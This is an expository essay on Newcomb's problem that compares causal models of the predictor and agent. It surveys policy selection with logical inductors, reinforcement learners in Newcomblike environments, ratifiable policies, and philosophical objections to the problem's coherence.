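The agent computes the prediction y before it chooses its act A, so there is an arrow from y to A. The predictor finishes before the agent's calculation produces an act, so there is no arrow from A to y. The predictor's reasoning depends on the policy, so there is an arrow from F to y. This graph is acyclic, and each policy has exactly one outcome for each value of N.

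The predictor in this model tries to forecast the act itself, unlike the one in the repaired transparent model, so the agent's policy can still defeat it. If the predictor leaves the box empty when it can't prove anything, a contrary agent takes only the closed box and averages $10,000 because the box is sometimes filled by mistake. A copying agent would make either forecast come true, so its payoff depends on the details of the predictor's search.

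The recommendation now depends on the encoding and also on when the agent applies it:

| Model | What the agent imagines changing | Before it computes y | After it computes y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | The act | One-box, by $979,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
| Common cause | The act | Two-box, by $1,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
| Common cause | The policy | One-box, by $979,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
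| Unrolled | The real act | Two-box, by $1,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 |
| Unrolled | The policy at every level | One-box, by $979,000 | Two-box, by $1,000 |

All the models agree once the agent treats y as a known constant.

Before the agent computes y, the loop model recommends one-boxing, but it relies on an arrow from A to y that is inconsistent with the order of computation. The unrolled model requires the predictor to observe a simulated act, but this predictor never runs the agent, so Neal's argument that the agent may be the simulation does not apply either. The common-cause model is the only one whose arrows and variables all appear in the computation. It favours one-boxing if the agent rates policies before it has worked out y, while the arrow from F to y still matters to it.

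### When the better predictor gets less

The computation runs in the same order in Slepnev's number game, where the human writes 9 and the agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage. Writing 1 is the agent's best reply to 9, since any higher number would get it nothing. The agent ends up with $1 because the human can count on it to reply this way.

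The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* lowers the highest number a player can write from 10 to 3, and the players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 3. Against an opponent who writes 1 or 2, writing 1 always pays $1. Writing 2 pays $2 if the opponent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the opponent expects a 1 and writes 2. If the opponent foresees correctly with probability p, writing 2 pays $2p on average, which is more than $1 whenever p is above one half. A player can therefore exploit an opponent whose forecasts are only slightly better than a coin toss.

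Commenters on the post compared this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A rock on the accelerator would win, which suggests that lacking intelligence can be an advantage. Another commenter replied that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose. A third noted that the human would do equally well by showing the number and leaving the room before the agent writes anything. In each case, one side's move is fixed before the other side responds.

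One commenter suggested that the agent should turn itself into a program that always writes 9. A human who knew about this would write 1, but one who didn't would still write 9, and then the human and the agent would both get nothing. To profit from a fixed policy, the agent has to adopt it before the human chooses, and the policy has to be simple enough for the human to foresee. The same two conditions apply to an agent that wants the million from a predictor with little computing power.

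### Choosing a policy before computing the forecast

The agent could stop thinking early. If it settles on one-boxing after a short search, the predictor can find a short proof that it one-boxes and fill the box. But *Predictable Exploration* notes that running an agent's calculation for less time also makes the agent less intelligent. The agent would do worse on every problem where longer thought helps. The post therefore suggests two stages, in which a short calculation chooses a policy and a long calculation supplies the knowledge that the policy uses. It calls this "a hackish version of logical updatelessness".

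*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) works out this idea using logical inductors. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simulated traders bet on them. Its probabilities improve the longer it runs. Demski's agent can run one for n steps, but it picks its policy after only f(n) steps. One possible f(n) he gives is log(n), which is about 14 when n is a million. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after n steps and returns an act.

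Let the predictor run for g(n) steps, fewer than n. The agent could compute the forecast in full, but if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can also compute which policy the agent picks. The agent doesn't yet know the forecast when it picks its policy, but it can take into account that the forecast depends on the policy, so it chooses to one-box predictably. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. Demski points out that the agent then needs to one-box only slightly more than 95% of the time. With the standing payoffs and filling error, this earns nearly $50 more than the $990,000 from always one-boxing.

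Demski nevertheless calls the method "just a dirty trick". It works only if the agent chooses its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the fact it would do better to ignore, and he offers no principled way to find that moment. If f grows more slowly, the method handles more problems correctly but takes longer to reach reasonable policies. In his example, an agent's creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers has a downside for the agent, but it prefers planting them to never existing. The agent has to choose its policy before it can infer that it exists, and if it can already infer this from its starting axioms or its senses, no moment is early enough.

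In the comments, Richard Ngo asked whether an even shorter calculation could choose how to make the choice. Martín Soto replied that extra layers can help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off, because the agent can still choose before it has learned enough or after it has learned too much. A general rule would require knowing in advance which information to use.

Demski also expects the method to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge, however slowly f grows. Crossing a bridge pays 10 and staying put pays 5. The agent sometimes explores, which means trying an option it wouldn't otherwise choose. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring. If the agent could prove that crossing pays 0, it would cross only when exploring, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would pay 0. The statement is therefore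 true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. As a result, the agent stops crossing and gets 5 instead of 10. Demski had not checked this proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

When two agents both use early policy selection, each would gain by fixing its policy first. Demski thinks games between such agents will probably change dramatically if their values of f(n) differ. In the number game, an agent that commits to 9 early enough for the other to notice gets $9. If both commit to 9 before either can notice, both get nothing.

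### Is the problem fair?

In the graph, the forecast depends on the policy the agent has when the predictor examines it, not on the calculation the agent carries out afterwards. The predictor can therefore respond to the agent while the agent treats the forecast as fixed, and no step requires the predictor to be wrong. This answers the complaint that the story contradicts itself.

A better objection concerns very weak predictors. Suppose a predictor is one line of code that always returns "two-boxing", accompanied by the claim that it does so only because it knows the agent will two-box. No agent should one-box when facing this program. One-boxing would average $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, because Q(F) is 0 for every F. The agent therefore has to know whether the forecast really depends on its policy before it gives up the $1,000. Finding that out takes calculation, and if the agent calculates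 for long enough, it will learn the forecast itself.

The proof-searching predictor also treats some one-boxers worse than others. It leaves the box empty if it can't find a proof, so an agent that decides to one-box only after a very long calculation gets the same empty box as a two-boxer. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's defence that the predictor rewards only what agents do.

Using a logical inductor as the predictor partly answers this objection. In Demski's version, if the agent's choices settle on one-boxing or two-boxing as n grows, the predictor eventually forecasts them correctly every time, whatever reasoning produced them. But the forecast for any particular n may still be wrong, so an agent that one-boxes may find the box empty.

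## What happens when agent and predictor adjust to each other over many rounds?

Suppose the agent and the predictor play one round a day. Each morning the predictor fills the box based on the agent's past choices, and each afternoon the agent chooses based on how earlier rounds went. The graph then has a separate policy and forecast for each round, with arrows from yesterday's policy to today's forecast and from today's forecast to today's policy.

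### A process that may or may not settle

Let xₜ be the agent's chance of one-boxing in round t and pₜ the predictor's estimate of that chance. In a simple case, the predictor expects the agent to choose as it did last time and announces its estimate, and the agent's response is a straight line:

```
pₜ := xₜ₋₁
xₜ := c + s × pₜ
```

If the predictor's estimate is p, the agent one-boxes with probability c + s × p, where c is its probability when the estimate is zero and s measures how strongly it reacts to the estimate. The estimate stays the same from one round to the next when p = c + s × p, so p = c/(1 − s). Each round multiplies the estimate's distance from this value by s, so the estimate converges to it if s lies between −1 and 1.

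With c = 0.2 and s = 0.5, an estimate that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375 on its way to 0.4. With c = 0.6 and s = −0.5, it also settles at 0.4, but it alternates above and below that value, moving to 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375. If the predictor draws its forecast at random using its estimate, and then fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, the box is full with probability 0.01 + 0.98 × p, so either agent ends up earning $402,600 per round on average.

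A chance must lie between 0 and 1, so the slope s of a straight-line response must lie between −1 and 1. At s = 1, c must be 0, which gives the copying agent. It confirms any estimate, so the process stays wherever it starts. At s = −1, c must be 1, which gives the contrary agent. An estimate of 0.3 leads to 0.7, then back to 0.3, and the process alternates forever unless it starts at the fixed point of one half.

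The agent's response can be steeper if it flattens out at 0 and 1. For example, an agent might one-box with probability 2 − 3p, cut off at those limits, where p is the predictor's estimate. The only estimate that reproduces itself is again one half. An estimate that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.8, then 0, then 1, after which it alternates between 0 and 1.

Whether the process settles also depends on how fast the agent adjusts. Suppose the contrary agent moves only a quarter of the way each round from its last probability to the one its rule gives. Its distance from one half then halves every round, so it settles there. An agent that moves the whole way each round has the same equilibrium equation, p = 1 − p, so the equation doesn't show which of them will settle.

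### When a loop is a fair summary

*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) gives conditions under which a causal model with a loop correctly describes such a process. The starting point is a set of differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change. The process must converge to the same resting state from every starting point, and must still do so when someone holds certain variables fixed. Intervening on the process and working out where it settles then gives the same result as deriving the causal model first and intervening on that.

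A row of weights joined by springs meets these conditions if there is friction. If someone pins one weight in a new place, the others come to rest in new positions. A standard model of rabbits and wolves doesn't meet them, because the two populations rise and fall forever. Holding the number of wolves fixed at a high level stops the cycle, and the rabbits die out. (Mooij and colleagues say that the rabbits die out for almost any fixed number of wolves, but with few enough wolves their equations make the rabbits multiply without limit.)

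The variables in such a model stand for settled values, not events at particular times. In the repeated Newcomb game, A would stand for the agent's settled rate of one-boxing and P for the predictor's settled estimate of that rate. The arrow from A to P then doesn't require backward causation, because it summarizes how earlier rounds influence later ones.

Mooij and colleagues point out that different processes can lead to the same causal model, which leaves out how fast they converge. They also insist on labelling each equation with the variable it belongs to. The labels matter for the copying agent, because at equilibrium its rule and the predictor's rule are the same equation, x = p. Without labels, a modeller couldn't tell which copy to delete when intervening on the agent.

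### Holding a variable fixed and changing it once

In their account, an intervention lasts from the beginning of the process to the end. A change in a single round has a very different effect. Take the agent with c = 0.2 and s = 0.5, which has settled at 0.4:

- If something holds its chance of one-boxing at 1 for good, the estimate is 1 from the next round on, and the agent earns $990,000 per round. Holding the chance at 0 gives $11,000.
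- If something raises the chance to 1 in one round only, that day's box is already full or empty, and the agent loses $600 on average. The estimate then jumps to 1 and falls back through 0.7 and 0.55 towards 0.4. The agent gains $1,174,800 in total over all the rounds, but its long-run average doesn't change.

The earnings from permanently holding the chance at 1 or 0 match the loop model's figures for do(A = 1) and do(A = 0) respectively. In repeated play, these figures describe two standing policies. They don't give someone who will meet the predictor only once a reason to one-box, because there is no later round for the act to influence.

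An agent that expects to return has an ordinary causal reason to one-box. If the predictor's next estimate equals the agent's current chance of one-boxing, one-boxing costs $1,000 today and adds $980,000 to the expected contents of the next box. This is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than 1/980 of a dollar today. In a round it knows to be the last, it does better to take both boxes.

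### Learning the value of acts

Whether a learner finds the better standing policy depends on what it experiments with. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The usual theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the outcome depends on the current state and the act. In a Newcomblike decision process, the outcome may also depend directly on the policy, meaning the agent's probabilities of choosing each act.

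Their motivating example is an experiment in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which it has chosen, careful driving may do better. But once a careful model is common on the roads, drivers learn that it always gives way and start cutting in front of it. The experiment misses this effect because it only measures careful driving when other drivers don't know to expect it.

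Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of what each act earns, mostly choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the policy. With the standing payoffs, and a predictor that draws its forecast from the policy and errs 1% of the time, such a learner finds:

| Policy's chance of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Earnings of the policy |
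|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing looks $1,000 better in every row, so the learner shifts towards it. As the learner two-boxes more, the box is full less often and both estimates fall, but they still differ by $1,000.

The outcome depends on what the predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A learner would then one-box. An earlier abstract, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), reports that unmodified learners facing Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma learned the acts with the highest expected utility.

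### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes with positive probability is a best act given that the agent follows that policy. Only the policy in the bottom row of the table is ratifiable, because two-boxing is the better act in every row.

Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. They assume that the learner's chance of choosing an act with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the policy converged to one that sometimes takes a worse act than it could, the better act would eventually get a higher estimate and the learner would switch to it, so the policy wouldn't have converged. Common methods such as Q-learning satisfy the accuracy condition if rewards vary continuously with the policy, the learner keeps trying every act and it uses suitable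 learning rates.

A learner that stops experimenting can get stuck on one-boxing because its estimates for two-boxing are no longer accurate. Even one that keeps experimenting may take a long time to stop one-boxing. Near a policy of always one-boxing, a single round's payoff has a standard deviation of about $100,000, so the learner needs roughly 9,900 trials of two-boxing before the standard error of its estimate falls to the $1,000 difference it is trying to detect.

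Requiring a policy to be ratifiable can reduce reward much more than it does in Newcomb's problem. In another example, the first of two acts always earns 1 more than the second, but the rewards for both fall quickly as the policy moves away from an even mixture. The best policy takes the first act with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5 on average. The only ratifiable policy always takes the first act and earns −24.

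### A case with a mixed answer

Some problems have a ratifiable policy that is also the best one. In Death in Damascus, which comes from Gibbard and Harper, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted his policy and will wait in the predicted city. In an uneven version that Bell and colleagues use, escaping Death is worth 10, meeting him in Damascus is worth 0, and meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5. Let d be the chance that the man stays in Damascus, and let Death draw his destination with the same probabilities:

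```
staying in Damascus:  10 × (1 − d)
fleeing to Aleppo:    10 × d + 5 × (1 − d)
```

If one city were better given d, a ratifiable policy would have to choose it with certainty. Death would then be waiting there, which would make the other city better. The two cities must therefore have equal value, which happens only at d = 1/3, where each is worth about 6.67. No other policy earns more. Always going to Aleppo earns 5, and always staying earns 0.

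Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if outcomes vary continuously with the policy. Their proof maps each policy to the set of policies that use only the acts that are best given that policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps from points to sets, then guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it ratifiable. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy, as when Death always goes to the city the agent is likelier to choose, and to Damascus when the two are equally likely. Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic because a predictor that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling responds smoothly to small changes in them.

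The agent may still be unable to learn a ratifiable policy. If it always takes the act it currently rates best, except for occasional random trials, it can't settle on a one-third chance, or on the even mixture that solves the original problem. It might visit each city about half the time overall, but on any given day it is much more likely to choose one city than the other, and Death is usually there. With a 1% chance of trying the other city, it would earn about 0.2 per day in the original problem, compared with 5 for tossing a coin.

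Softmax learners choose acts with higher estimated value more often, and a "temperature" controls how strong this preference is. In simulations of the uneven version, they reliably found the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts where such a learner almost surely never converges. Its only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. Near that mixture, taking an act more often raises its reward, which pushes the learner away from the mixture. They conjecture that learners also fail to converge in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays the learner's own mixture, if the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In their simulations of this game, learners kept cycling through the three moves, and the cycles kept getting longer.

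### Learning the value of policies

A learner can instead assign values to whole policies. It would follow one policy long enough for the predictor to adapt, record the earnings, and then do the same with another. In Newcomb's problem it would compare the last column of the table and choose one-boxing, the recommendation that follows from intervening on the policy. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work usually shows such learners converging to the best of the policies they consider, but that nobody yet knows how practical this approach is.

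In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that rates each policy by its worst outcome over a set of hypotheses it has no basis for weighting. Their Newcomb's problem has $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + 1 − α. Raising p therefore increases the expected payoff when 10 × (2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent one-boxed above that threshold and two-boxed below it.

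Aryal and colleagues gave this agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to discover the dependence. Because the problem was fully known, there was also no worst case to guard against. The agent's one-boxing therefore came from rating policies, not from pessimism.

### Learners that predict themselves

Researchers can choose one of these approaches without saying so. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) notes in its conclusions that its results implicitly used causal decision theory, and it leaves questions like those in Newcomb's problem open.

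In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own behaviour along with everything else. An agent's act is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents are doing. The agent chooses by conditioning on its act, as evidential decision theory recommends.

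Play in a repeated game provably comes close to what is called a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe and rules out no possible history. Every agent then responds optimally to its own beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what happens. This concept draws on Spohn's dependency equilibria. When agents treat their own policy as independent of everyone else's, the result reduces to an older one by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

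Whether cooperation becomes the better choice can depend heavily on the agents' prior. Suppose two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with Spohn's payoffs, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool. Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool defects in every round so far, given that the other player does too. After a run of joint defection, the odds that the other is a copy are α × m to (1 − α) × m², because independent players would have to defect separately. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once a copy is more than 50% likely, which requires α > m/(1 + m).

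At the start m is 1, so agents with α = 0.3 defect. If m falls towards 0.25 over the rounds, the threshold for cooperating falls towards 0.2, so these agents eventually start cooperating and never stop. Agents with α = 0.15 defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents.

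Once the agents cooperate in every round, neither tests its belief that if it defected, the other would too. If an accident then makes one of them defect, the other still cooperates in that round because its policy hasn't changed. Exact copies with the same history can't act differently, so both agents must now assign probability zero to the hypothesis that they are copies, and both defect from then on.

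## Do the facts of a case settle which model is right?

As long as the agents ignore the forecast, a loop, a common cause and an unrolled simulation all imply the same record of ordinary play, in which 99% of one-boxers find the million and 99% of two-boxers don't. Aryal and colleagues assume that Newcomb's problem has a definite causal structure when they write that causal and evidential agents both fail to capture it. Others think the story leaves out a fact the answer depends on, or that the story makes no sense.

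Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a predictor's high overall success rate doesn't tell us how accurate it is for each kind of player, so the solution is indeterminate. *When to take one box, when to take two* replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for both kinds, as the 99% predictor has. Wolpert and Benford claim that the story is still incomplete even with this requirement.

### Two games in one story

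Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, describe two reasoners, whom they call Fearful and Realist. Both start from the joint probability of act and forecast, meaning the probability of each of the four combinations. Writing Pr for probability, one can split it into factors in two ways:

```
Fearful:  Pr(A, P) = Pr(A) × Pr(P | A)
Realist:  Pr(A, P) = Pr(P) × Pr(A | P)
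```

In Fearful's game, the predictor sets Pr(P | A), its accuracy for each kind of act, and the agent sets only Pr(A). The expected payoffs are then the evidential ones, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent should one-box.

In Realist's game, the predictor sets Pr(P). The agent chooses later without knowing the forecast, so it picks a single probability of one-boxing that applies whatever the forecast was. By the usual dominance argument, it should two-box.

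Each game has one correct answer, and both reasoners maximise their expected payoff. On this view, the paradox arises because the story suggests that the agent can set Pr(A | P) freely while the predictor sets Pr(P | A) freely. Wolpert and Benford prove that they can't both do so. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α, which is more than one half, whichever act the agent takes. Suppose also that the agent one-boxes with probability z, independently of the forecast. The odds of one-boxing to two-boxing are then:

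```
after a forecast of one-boxing:  α × z to (1 − α) × (1 − z)
after a forecast of two-boxing:  (1 − α) × z to α × (1 − z)
```

Independence requires the two odds to be equal, so α² = (1 − α)² and α = 0.5, unless z is 0 or 1. For a perfect predictor, the equation in the paper's appendix divides by zero, but the conclusion still holds. Adding up accuracies also shows the conflict. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing with probability q, independently of the act, is right about one-boxers with probability q and about two-boxers with probability 1 − q. These add up to 100%, but Newcomb's predictor needs 99% for each.

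*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), a fuller version of the paper, considers three ways of merging the games. Some combinations of strategies violate the laws of probability if each side may use its strategies from either game, or if the agent plays Realist's part while the predictor plays Fearful's. The reverse arrangement is the same as Realist's game. The 2009 paper calls a game "over-played" if some combination of strategies leaves no possible joint distribution, and "under-played" if some combination leaves several. In the loop model with a perfect predictor, the contrary and copying agents cause the same two failures.

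A later correction to the proof uses the symmetry of statistical independence. If the act doesn't depend on the forecast, the forecast doesn't depend on the act. Two-boxers affirm this independence and one-boxers deny it, so they contradict each other. This argument is shorter and also works for a perfect predictor, but it obscures the exception for z = 0 and z = 1, where the agent is certain to take one particular act. Such an agent fits both descriptions, because an act that doesn't vary can't be correlated with anything. The correction doesn't change the best choice in either game.

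### What the factors leave out

The two-boxer claims that neither the act nor the forecast causes the other. The corrected argument assumes that the two are therefore statistically independent, an assumption that is easier to miss in the original. This inference is invalid if they have a common cause, such as a policy that the predictor reads.

*When to take one box, when to take two* objects to Wolpert and Benford that Realist's game removes the predictor's skill, the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, and that two-boxers don't need to remove it. They can accept that the act is evidence about what is in the box and still leave that evidence out when they rate their options, as in David Lewis's version of causal decision theory.

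Wolpert and Benford say that there are only two factorings because there are only two variables. Adding the policy F as a third variable allows another, Pr(F) × Pr(A | F) × Pr(P | F). But a factoring doesn't determine a causal model. If half of all agents one-box and the predictor is 99% accurate for either choice, the four combinations of choice and prediction have probabilities 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495, and both of Wolpert and Benford's factorings fit them. Their two games differ in which factor stays the same when the agent changes its choice. This is a causal question, although they say that their solution doesn't need the concept of causality.

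This matters for their claim that timing is irrelevant. They note that their mathematics is the same if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the act, perhaps by watching it. But causal decision theory would then recommend one-boxing, as it does when an accomplice can empty the box after seeing the choice. They concede in a footnote that turning Fearful's game into an ordinary one would require the agent to move first, which contradicts the story. So the story rules out one of the two games as a causal description, although the joint probabilities don't.

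They also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant. It is irrelevant to the incompatibility, which arises for any α above one half, but the paradox also requires enough accuracy for the two games to recommend different choices. At 50.02% accuracy, Fearful's game pays $500,200 on average for one-boxing and $500,800 for two-boxing, so both games recommend two-boxing.

### Is the problem a disguised Liar?

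Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks that looking for a causal model is a mistake. He builds on a late remark by the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, which climbs all the way round and returns to its starting point. For Slezak, the predictor is a mirror, and the agent is playing a prisoner's dilemma against itself. He reduces the problem to two statements:

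- a: I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts.
- b: The predictor forecasts whatever I choose.

Substituting b into a gives "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose". This has the same form as the Liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

Slezak also argues against common-cause models in which the predictor scans the agent's brain. If the scanned state is the decision itself, it occurs too late to influence the forecast. If it is an earlier state, the agent might still decide differently, and the predictor has scanned the wrong state. Simon Burgess had suggested that an agent can influence the common cause by committing to one-boxing. Slezak sees this as an attempt to trick the predictor by separating the commitment from the choice.

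An actual program shows where this argument applies. Suppose a file contains the agent's program. At nine o'clock, the predictor copies the file, runs the copy, and either fills the box or leaves it empty. At noon, the agent's computer runs the original. If the program always returns "both boxes", the predictor leaves the box empty 99% of the time, and if it always returns "one box", the predictor fills the box 99% of the time, with no contradiction in either case.

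Slezak's statement a describes a contrary agent, and his derivation gives the loop model's result that there is no solution when such an agent faces a perfect predictor. But an agent that wants money has no reason to follow statement a. A two-boxer, for instance, takes both boxes whatever the predictor forecast.

The file also avoids Slezak's objection to the brain scan. The file exists before the act and still determines it, so the predictor has read the right thing. The objection does apply if someone edits the file between nine and noon.

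His proposal for a laboratory version has the causal structure he rejects. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, and a computer could fill the box in that interval. The early brain activity would lead to both how the box is filled and the choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* calls such a short gap between prediction and choice ridiculous.

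### Is the problem impossible to understand?

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand the problem well enough to solve it. The agent must believe the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take, and they ask in which circumstances the agent will take them. These can't be circumstances in which the agent has no belief about a forecast, because taking both boxes would then be obviously right and there would be no puzzle. So these must be circumstances in which the agent believes the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take. This description also contains the phrase "how many boxes it will take", so the same question arises, and the full description is infinitely long. Maitzen and Wilson don't accept "those circumstances" as an answer, because somebody would still have to say what the circumstances are.

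They make the same objection to a prisoner's dilemma played once. They think a rational player cooperates only if she believes the other player will, so the first player's payoff depends on what the second believes about the first player's beliefs about the second, and so on. They don't object to the repeated game, because tit for tat starts by cooperating without any such belief.

One reply to Maitzen and Wilson is that we can identify circumstances without describing everything in them. "How many boxes will the person in this room take at noon?" is a complete question, even if one of that person's beliefs is about the answer. The program case is even clearer. The predictor runs file X with file Y as its input, where Y contains the instructions for the game. Those instructions can include the sentence "the predictor has run file X with file Y as its input", which refers to Y by name, so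 Y doesn't need to contain a copy of itself.

Two programs that run each other in full produce a real regress, though anyone can describe them in a few lines. Neither program finishes, but failing to finish is not a general feature of Newcomb's problem.

Maitzen and Wilson consider the objection that the problem needs only conditional probabilities, such as a high probability of a full box given one-boxing. They answer that a rational agent gives one-boxing zero probability unless it already accepts these conditional probabilities, and that they are undefined if one-boxing has zero probability. With an actual predictor, the agent can get them from the record of earlier players before it forms any view about its own act. This removes the circularity, but evidential decision theory still can't be used to compare the options once the agent is certain of its choice.

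In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess also defends the legitimacy of Newcomb's problem against Maitzen and Wilson and against Slezak. He compares it to the toxin puzzle and concludes that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

### What an experimenter could find out

The philosopher Arif Ahmed wrote in 2014 that no real person has faced or ever will face Newcomb's problem, even with a predictor that is right only 90% of the time. *When to take one box, when to take two* disagrees, because a predictor needs only enough accuracy for evidential and causal decision theory to recommend different acts. Present-day technology could achieve that accuracy using statistical patterns in people's backgrounds.

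The experiment is simpler with programs. There are 1,000 of them, all of which ignore the forecast, and half one-box while half two-box. The predictor, which has a 1% error rate, fills the boxes at nine, and the programs run at noon. The experimenter can leave the programs alone, override their outputs at random at noon, or replace the programs at random before or after nine. Each cell of the table gives the number of the 500 one-boxers that should find the million, followed by the number of the 500 two-boxers that should.

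| What the experimenter does | Feedback loop | Common cause, predictor reads the policy | Common cause, predictor reads the predisposition | Unrolled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programs alone | 495 and 5 | 495 and 5 | 495 and 5 | 495 and 5 |
| Overrides the acts at noon | 495 and 5 | 250 and 250 | 250 and 250 | 250 and 250 |
| Replaces programs before nine | 495 and 5 | 495 and 5 | 250 and 250 | 495 and 5 |
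| Replaces programs after nine | 495 and 5 | 250 and 250 | 250 and 250 | 250 and 250 |

For a program, the "predisposition" could be its author's usual style of programming, which the predictor might study without opening the file.

Overriding the acts tests for the loop. Chance would typically move the counts of 250 by about 8, so the two outcomes would be easy to tell apart. As in the lottery with 1,000 players, the predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments. If a computer generated them from a starting number chosen at eight, the predictor could work them out and fill the boxes to match. The result would then be 495 and 5 even though no act influenced any box.

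Replacing programs before nine shows what the predictor reads. For people, the question is whether the examination detects anything that depends on how they make decisions. Sjölander contrasts age, sex and education with eye movements, body language and neural activity, all of which a person's decision theory could affect. If the result is 250 and 250, the predictor reads only predispositions, and intervening on the policy favours two-boxing, as intervening on the act does.

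If the common-cause model has only one node for the policy, it implies that replacing the program after nine changes a forecast the predictor made hours earlier. The model needs one node for the policy at nine, which influences the forecast, and another for the policy at noon, which produces the act. The two policies are the same unless something intervenes, and the table assumes that the modeller has given them separate nodes.

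A person who reconsiders after the examination is in a similar position, except that nobody chose the change at random. *When to take one box, when to take two* requires that participants be free to reconsider and change their minds, and that nothing they learn while deliberating alters their estimate of the predictor's accuracy. The predictor must therefore be right about 99% of those who change their minds and 99% of those who don't. An experimenter could check this by asking participants for their first inclination once the boxes are full. If the forecasts for those who change their minds match their final choices, the examination must have detected whatever later changed their minds. If the forecasts match their first inclinations instead, this isn't a genuine Newcomb predictor.

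None of these trials distinguishes the unrolled model from a common-cause model in which the predictor reads the policy. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to interfere with the predictor's own run of the program, for instance by replacing its output with a coin toss. The box will follow the coin 99% of the time if the predictor relies on a simulation, but if the predictor only inspects the code, there is no simulated act to replace.

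The arrow from forecast to act requires agents whose programs use the forecast. Suppose that 1,000 copying agents each learn the forecast by running the predictor's program, and that the experimenter then fills their boxes by coin toss instead of by forecast. In the loop model, every act matches the box, so about 500 agents one-box. In an unrolled model whose default answer is one-boxing, all 1,000 one-box, because each agent responds to its own run of the predictor, not to the box.

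### What no trial settles

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, editing the source code before or after it is copied can't settle whether the physical or the logical model is right. If an experimenter edits only one copy and the other behaves as before, someone who uses the logical model can reply that the edited copy now computes a different function.

The physical and logical models differ when two programs share no source. Suppose two teams independently write programs that return the same act in every case. Editing either program leaves the other unchanged, so the physical model has no arrow between them. In the logical model, both acts would be different if the function the programs compute had a different output. An experimenter can change both acts by editing both programs, but then they still match because of the experimenter's decision. MacDermott and colleagues likewise know of no experiment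 that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention.

One-boxers and two-boxers could also agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what to do. In an undisturbed game, nobody replaces the program or overrides its output. At noon, it repeats a calculation that its copy completed at nine. The trials therefore don't settle whether deciding is more like changing the program before it is copied or changing one copy afterwards, which is also the open question for twins.
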